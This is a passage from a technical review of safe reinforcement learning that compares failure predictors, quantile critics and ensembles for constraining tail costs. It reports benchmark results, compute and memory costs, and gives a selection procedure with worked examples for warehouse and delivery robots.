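The experiments also used PointGoal1 and PointButton1, shortened to 400 steps, with a budget of 10. Each method had ten training runs of 5 million steps, and each finished policy had 100 test episodes. In this table, WCSAC and ORAC constrain the worst quarter of costs.

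| Method | PointGoal1: reward | Mean cost | Worst quarter | PointButton1: reward | Mean cost | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| ORAC | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

On PointGoal1, ORAC cut the worst-quarter cost by two-thirds and lost only 7% of the reward. On PointButton1, it still slightly exceeded the budget. When the constraint applied to the worst half instead, ORAC met it on both tasks, with costs of 8.9 and 9.6. WCSAC's tail costs were close to ORAC's throughout, so the improvement over SAC-Lagrangian came mostly from what the two methods share rather than from ORAC's optimistic exploration.

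It isn't clear that McCarthy and colleagues needed a tail critic to reduce the highest costs. The ratio of the worst quarter's cost to the mean was higher under ORAC than under SAC-Lagrangian, at 2.6 versus 2.0 on PointGoal1 and 2.7 versus 1.8 on PointButton1. ORAC's tail shrank because cost fell overall. A stricter limit on mean cost might have had the same effect, but they didn't test SAC-Lagrangian with one.

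How WCSAC computed CVaR also mattered. In a separate comparison with five runs each, its worst-half cost on PointButton1 was 25.8 when it averaged the upper quantiles of an IQN, and 13.0 when it used a version of the threshold formula from the section on distributional critics. The main experiments used this version for both WCSAC and ORAC.

In CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy use with random power cuts, ORAC kept the worst 5% of monthly costs at 703, under the limit of 720, while SAC-Lagrangian's were 861. However, ORAC's reward was much lower, at −1,299 compared with −606 for SAC-Lagrangian.

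### SL-SAC and whether the findings conflict

SL-SAC combines a quantile cost critic with an ensemble of reward critics, which are trained with random noise to keep them different. Keswani and colleagues tested it on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 25, using five training runs per method and 30 test episodes. Its mean cost was within budget on all ten tasks and was the lowest, or tied for lowest, on seven. On Walker2d, its mean cost was 5.1 with a return of 3,004, compared with 29.1 and 2,705 for WCSAC.

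The published results don't include episode tails, although SL-SAC measures them during training to set λ. On HalfCheetah the mean cost was 0, so the tail in those tests must also have been 0. On PointGoal1 the mean cost was 16.9, so the worst tenth of episodes could have averaged anywhere from 17 to 169. SL-SAC also constrains only the worst half of costs, so the worst tenth could exceed the budget even if training worked perfectly.

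Keswani and colleagues did vary α, and found that lower values reduced mean cost without much loss of return. With α = 1, which uses only the mean, costs were often near or above the budget. But a lower α also makes the constraint stricter, so this test, like ORAC's, still needs a comparison with a mean-cost method that has a lower budget.

SL-SAC's results don't contradict Tetteh and Fleming's, because the two studies report different quantities. ORAC's results on PointGoal1 are harder to reconcile with theirs. The worst tenth can cost at most 2.5 times as much as the worst quarter, so ORAC's worst-tenth cost was at most 25, or 2.5 times its budget. The lowest figure in Tetteh and Fleming's table is 4.4 times the budget. ORAC therefore came much closer to keeping tail costs within budget, and it kept most of its reward.

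McCarthy and colleagues used a different version of the task, though, with shorter episodes and longer simulation steps, and they trained for 5 million steps instead of 1 million. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same version, so Tetteh and Fleming's failures are evidence about the methods and settings they tried but don't prove that the tail in PointGoal1 is uncontrollable.

Settings can matter more than the choice of critic. Tetteh and Fleming report a mean cost of 308 for SAC-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, while Keswani and colleagues report 7.2 for the same algorithm with the same budget. On PointGoal1, they report 48 and 20, respectively. When a baseline varies this much between studies, it is hard to attribute a lower cost to any one part of a new method.

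## What each estimator costs and how to choose one

No published study seems to have compared a short-horizon predictor, a distributional critic and an ensemble on the same task with the same data. The closest studies combine two of the three. Ju, Peters and Arenz train an ensemble of short-horizon predictors, and Li and colleagues train an ensemble of quantile critics. A designer therefore can't look up which family is most accurate, and has to choose based on the resources each one uses and the requirements of the task.

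### Network size

For example, a critic with 62 inputs (say, 60 sensor readings and two motor commands), two hidden layers of 256 units and one output has 82,177 parameters. Each unit has one weight per input plus one constant, so the three layers contain 63 × 256 = 16,128, 257 × 256 = 65,792 and 257 parameters. Predicting 32 quantiles changes only the last layer, which grows to 257 × 32 = 8,224 parameters. In the table, ensemble members with a shared trunk have the same hidden layers but separate output layers.

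| Estimator | Parameters | Error terms per transition |
|---|---|---|
| One output | 82,177 | 1 |
| 32 quantiles | 90,144 | 1,024 |
| Five separate networks, one output each | 410,885 | 5 |
| Five outputs on a shared trunk | 83,205 | 5 |
| Five separate networks, 32 quantiles each, pooled targets | 450,720 | 25,600 |

A quantile critic is about 10% larger than a mean critic, while an ensemble of five is five times as large. The quantile loss compares 32 predictions with 32 targets, giving 1,024 error terms per transition. These terms add only a few percent to the training computation, because running and updating the network takes about 270,000 multiplications per transition (90,000 forward and 180,000 backward). Pooling targets across the ensemble takes more computation, since each of the five critics compares its 32 quantiles with all 160 pooled targets. With 200 quantiles per critic, the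 pooled loss would have a million terms and could take as long to compute as the networks.

Memory is rarely a reason to avoid an ensemble of small networks. At four bytes per parameter, the five quantile critics take up 1.8 MB. Training needs about five times as much because it also stores the gradients, the optimiser's running averages and the delayed copies that supply bootstrapping targets. By comparison, a buffer of a million transitions, the size Li and colleagues use for navigation, takes up about 500 MB if each transition contains 125 numbers.

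Memory use matters more for robot policies built on large pretrained models. The largest policy that Römer, Seeliger and colleagues tested has 6 billion parameters, so a second copy takes another 12 GB at two bytes per parameter.

### Data and tuning

Fitting a short-horizon predictor can take seconds, as it did for Podolinsky and colleagues, but collecting the runs to train it on takes much longer. Feng and colleagues used 50,000 runs of their frozen driving policy, which would take one robot about 17 days of continuous driving if each run lasted 30 seconds.

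When the policy changes, the predictor needs data from new runs, and a safer policy requires more of them because it fails less often. If the predictor needs 250 failures, collecting them takes about 50,000 runs with a policy that fails once in 200 runs and about 500,000 with one that fails once in 2,000.

Labelling can take almost no work. *ReAP* (2026) trains a failure monitor for robot arms using only the final outcome of each run, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. The target is 0 throughout a successful run, and in a failed run it rises steadily from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last. However, this makes the target depend on the length of the run. If the robot drops an object at step 100, the target at that step is about 0.25 in a 400-step run and 0.5 in a 200-step run. The output is therefore a danger score, and the designer has to measure its warning time separately.

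A bootstrapped cost critic learns from the data that the policy collects anyway and can reuse old transitions after the policy changes, but its data must include failures. During 512,000 training steps, the simulated car that Li and colleagues trained with COX-Q crashed or left the road 1,665 times in the overtaking task, 1,123 times at the intersection and 1,794 times at the T-junction. With ORAC's exploration rule and the same kind of critics, the counts were two to three times as high. The exploration rule can therefore affect the number of failures during data collection more than the choice of critic does.

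Critics also take more effort to tune, because testing a new setting usually means retraining the policy. Li and colleagues used different discount factors, numbers of quantiles and numbers of dropped outputs for different groups of tasks. For two of the three groups, they found no settings that made the original ORAC stable. They trained each driving method only once because training took so long.

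A basic short-horizon predictor has three main settings (the horizon, the class weighting and the alarm threshold), and a designer can test all three on stored runs. More elaborate versions lose this advantage. Ju, Peters and Arenz list 13 settings for their critic, its action filter and the related policy loss.

### Delay at run time

One evaluation of the small critic takes about 82,000 multiplications. A processor that performs a billion per second takes 0.08 milliseconds to evaluate one critic and 0.4 milliseconds to evaluate five. A robot that acts 50 times per second has 20 milliseconds per step.

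Action filters multiply this computation. In continuous tasks, Kwon and colleagues' shield scores eight candidate actions with four critics, or 32 evaluations per step. Adding candidates doesn't always help much. For their simulated cheetah, going from one candidate to 16 raised the share of decisions with at least one acceptable candidate from 78.5% to 79.5%. Ju, Peters and Arenz don't use candidates. They calculate how the safety score changes with the action and use a formula to find the smallest correction, so the robot doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

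Podolinsky and colleagues measured the computing requirements of their own detector and eight others for large robot policies. Theirs adds 0.12 milliseconds per decision on a graphics card, where the policy itself takes 54 milliseconds, and 0.94 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. STAC, which checks whether the policy's actions are consistent, needs no training but adds 21 milliseconds on the graphics card. Another detector, which compares each observation with stored examples, takes only 0.4 seconds to fit but can be far too slow to run, because it needs 369 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor. It also needs 3 GB of memory.

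### What cheaper ensembles lose

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues tested several ways to speed up their ensemble on a real robot. The policy starts from a random point and produces a movement through a series of corrections. The detector can compare the copies of the policy at several points in that series, and for several random starts. The policy alone takes about 170 milliseconds per decision.

| Version | Points × random starts | Balanced accuracy | Added delay |
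|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 4 × 8 | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two copies | 4 × 8 | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two copies | 1 × 8 | 72% | 49 ms |
| Two copies | 1 × 1 | 70% | 32 ms |
| One copy, plus the same copy with noisy weights | 1 × 1 | 68% | 29 ms |

With two copies, making fewer comparisons cut the delay by almost two-thirds and lowered accuracy by three points. Adding random noise to the first copy's weights instead of training a second copy lowered accuracy by another two points. This saved almost no time per decision but avoided a second round of fine-tuning. The gap between the last two rows is about as large as the variation between their repeated experiments.

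Dropout is a similar shortcut. It runs one network several times with different units switched off at random and treats the variation in the outputs as uncertainty. It saves training and memory, but each run still takes time. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues describe full ensembles as more powerful than dropout but didn't test dropout, so their result for noisy weights is only indirect evidence of how much worse it would perform.

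Another weakness of a two-member ensemble is that its predictions can be close by chance. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the two predictions will fall within 0.1σ of each other about 6% of the time. With five members, the chance that all the predictions fall within a range that narrow is about 6 in a million.

Kwon and colleagues varied the number of critics in their dark-room navigation task. Mean cost was 1.66 for the original policy without a shield, 1.24 with one critic, 1.36 with two and 0.92 with four. One critic gave more than half of the cost reduction that four gave. Reward rose with the number of critics, from 0.77 with one to 0.84 with two and 0.90 with four. The reported error margins cover variation between test runs but not between training runs, so the poor result with two critics may be due to chance in training.

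A shared trunk saves the most parameters, but it can also cause the members to make the same errors. If the hidden layers represent an unfamiliar wet floor the same way as a dry one, every output layer receives the same input and the members are likely to agree. Li and colleagues used a shared trunk for driving but didn't compare it with separate networks. They warn that training all critics on pooled quantiles may suppress their differences in unfamiliar states. For networks as small as the example above, sharing a trunk saves about 1.3 MB, which is too little to justify the risk of losing the disagreement that the ensemble is meant to provide.

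### The options side by side

| Estimator | What it estimates | What it misses | Main cost | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon predictor | chance of failure within H steps | later harm, severity, lack of data | new runs after each policy change | calibration and warning times on held-out failures |
| Quantile critic | distribution of the cost-to-go | very rare costs, lack of data | tuning within policy training | audit from restarted simulator states |
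| Ensemble of mean critics | average cost-to-go, with disagreement | size of the tail, shared errors | five networks | comparison with measured costs, and a hazard left out of training |
| Ensemble of short-horizon predictors | chance of failure within H steps, with disagreement | later harm, severity, shared errors | new runs and five networks | calibration, warning times and a left-out hazard |
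| Ensemble of quantile critics | distribution of the cost-to-go, with disagreement | very rare costs, shared errors | five networks, larger loss, tuning | restart audit and a left-out hazard |

### A selection procedure

Five questions settle most of the choice.

1. Is the harm one event or an accumulating total? A short-horizon predictor suits a single event such as a collision. A total needs a cost-to-go critic, and the agent should also track how much of the budget remains.
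2. How long does an intervention take? The horizon has to cover sensing, confirmation and the manoeuvre itself, with some margin. If no workable horizon is long enough, the agent needs a critic even for a single event.
3. Does the danger come from chance or from unfamiliar situations? One well-calibrated estimator is enough for chance. If the agent will meet situations missing from its data, use separate ensemble members, and test them on a hazard left out of training.
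4. Can the simulator restart from a saved state? If so, audit a quantile critic before its tail estimates influence any decision. Otherwise, rely on mean cost with a stricter limit and measure the tail over complete episodes.
5. Is the policy frozen? Direct labels stay valid while the policy and its surroundings stay the same. For a policy that is still learning, a bootstrapped critic that takes actions as input is usually the better choice.

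Kwon and colleagues provide some evidence for tracking the remaining budget. They compared a shield that penalises only the predicted cost above the remaining budget with one that penalises all predicted cost. At the same penalty strength, the budget-aware shield earned more reward (0.77 against 0.63) at slightly lower cost (1.75 against 1.83). At the highest strength they tested, it again earned more reward, but at a higher cost.

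### A collision alarm for a warehouse robot

Suppose a warehouse robot has a frozen driving policy, acts ten times per second and travels at up to 1.5 metres per second. Braking from top speed at 1.5 metres per second squared takes one second. Sensing and computation take another 0.1 seconds, and waiting for three high readings in a row takes 0.2 seconds. An alarm is therefore useful only if the first high reading comes at least 1.3 seconds, or 13 steps, before the collision.

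The harm is a single event, a collision. The robot's response is always to brake, and its policy doesn't change. A short-horizon predictor with H = 20 suits these conditions and leaves a margin of seven steps. A distributional critic could also predict how severe each collision would be, but the robot should brake regardless of severity.

If the robot collides once in 500 one-minute runs, 100,000 simulated runs produce about 200 collisions. The runs add up to 69 days of driving, which 200 simulators running at normal speed can finish in a little over eight hours. The designer holds out 60 of the collisions for testing. If the alarm catches 54 of them in time, the measured recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 96%.

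Suppose the true recall is 90% and the alarm goes off in 2% of safe runs. In 10,000 runs, it detects 18 of 20 collisions and stops the robot unnecessarily about 200 times. Only 8% of alarms are correct, but at five seconds per stop, the stops take a total of 18 minutes out of 167 hours of driving. If each alarm instead called a worker for five minutes, the total would be 18 hours, so automatic braking is clearly the better response here.

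Warehouses also get new racks and vehicles that were not in the predictor's training data. Five separate predictors would take up 1.6 MB and run in under a millisecond, so a full ensemble is practical. The average prediction can trigger the brakes, while high disagreement makes the robot slow down. To test this, the designer trains the ensemble on data without forklifts and checks whether disagreement rises when one appears. If it doesn't, the robot needs another way to detect unfamiliar objects.

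### A policy in training under a cost budget

Suppose a delivery robot is learning in a simulator. An episode lasts 400 steps, each step in contact with an obstacle has a cost of 1, and the discount factor is 0.975. The designer wants the worst tenth of episodes to average a cost of no more than 10.

The designer needs a cost-to-go critic because a short-horizon predictor is a poor fit. The discounted cost-to-go can reach 40, and a 25-step estimate could miss 21 of that. The policy also changes with every update, so the predictor's labels keep going out of date.

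The least demanding approach uses an ensemble of mean critics and limits mean cost to 1 per episode. The average cost over the worst tenth of episodes can't exceed ten times the mean, so this limit keeps it to at most 10. The penalty weight should be based on measured episode costs. If the policy still completes its deliveries under this limit, a tail critic is unnecessary.

If the strict limit makes the robot too cautious, the designer can give each critic 32 quantiles and penalise CVaR at 0.1 instead. With these settings, an episode budget of 10 corresponds to a discounted budget of about 1.0 if costs arrive evenly. The usual Huber threshold of 1 would be about as large as the discounted budget, so a value such as 0.05 is safer.

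Before trusting the tail estimates, the designer should repeat the audit in which Prasad refuted 40% to 95% of the strongest predicted trade-offs. Testing two actions in each of 50 states, with 2,000 rollouts for each action in each state, takes 200,000 rollouts. If an average of 200 steps remain in the episode, that is 40 million steps, which may be many times more than training took. Running them would take about half an hour on a simulator that runs 20,000 steps per second, but 22 hours on one that runs 500. The audit should also test for underestimated risks.

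If the critic fails the audit, the designer should return to the mean limit and raise it gradually from 1, checking the tail of each finished policy. A check with 1,000 episodes takes 400,000 steps and averages the costs of the worst 100. Raising the limit gives up the guarantee that the average cost of the worst tenth stays within 10, so the designer has to confirm this from the checks. Once a policy passes, the designer can freeze it, collect new runs and add a short-horizon collision alarm.
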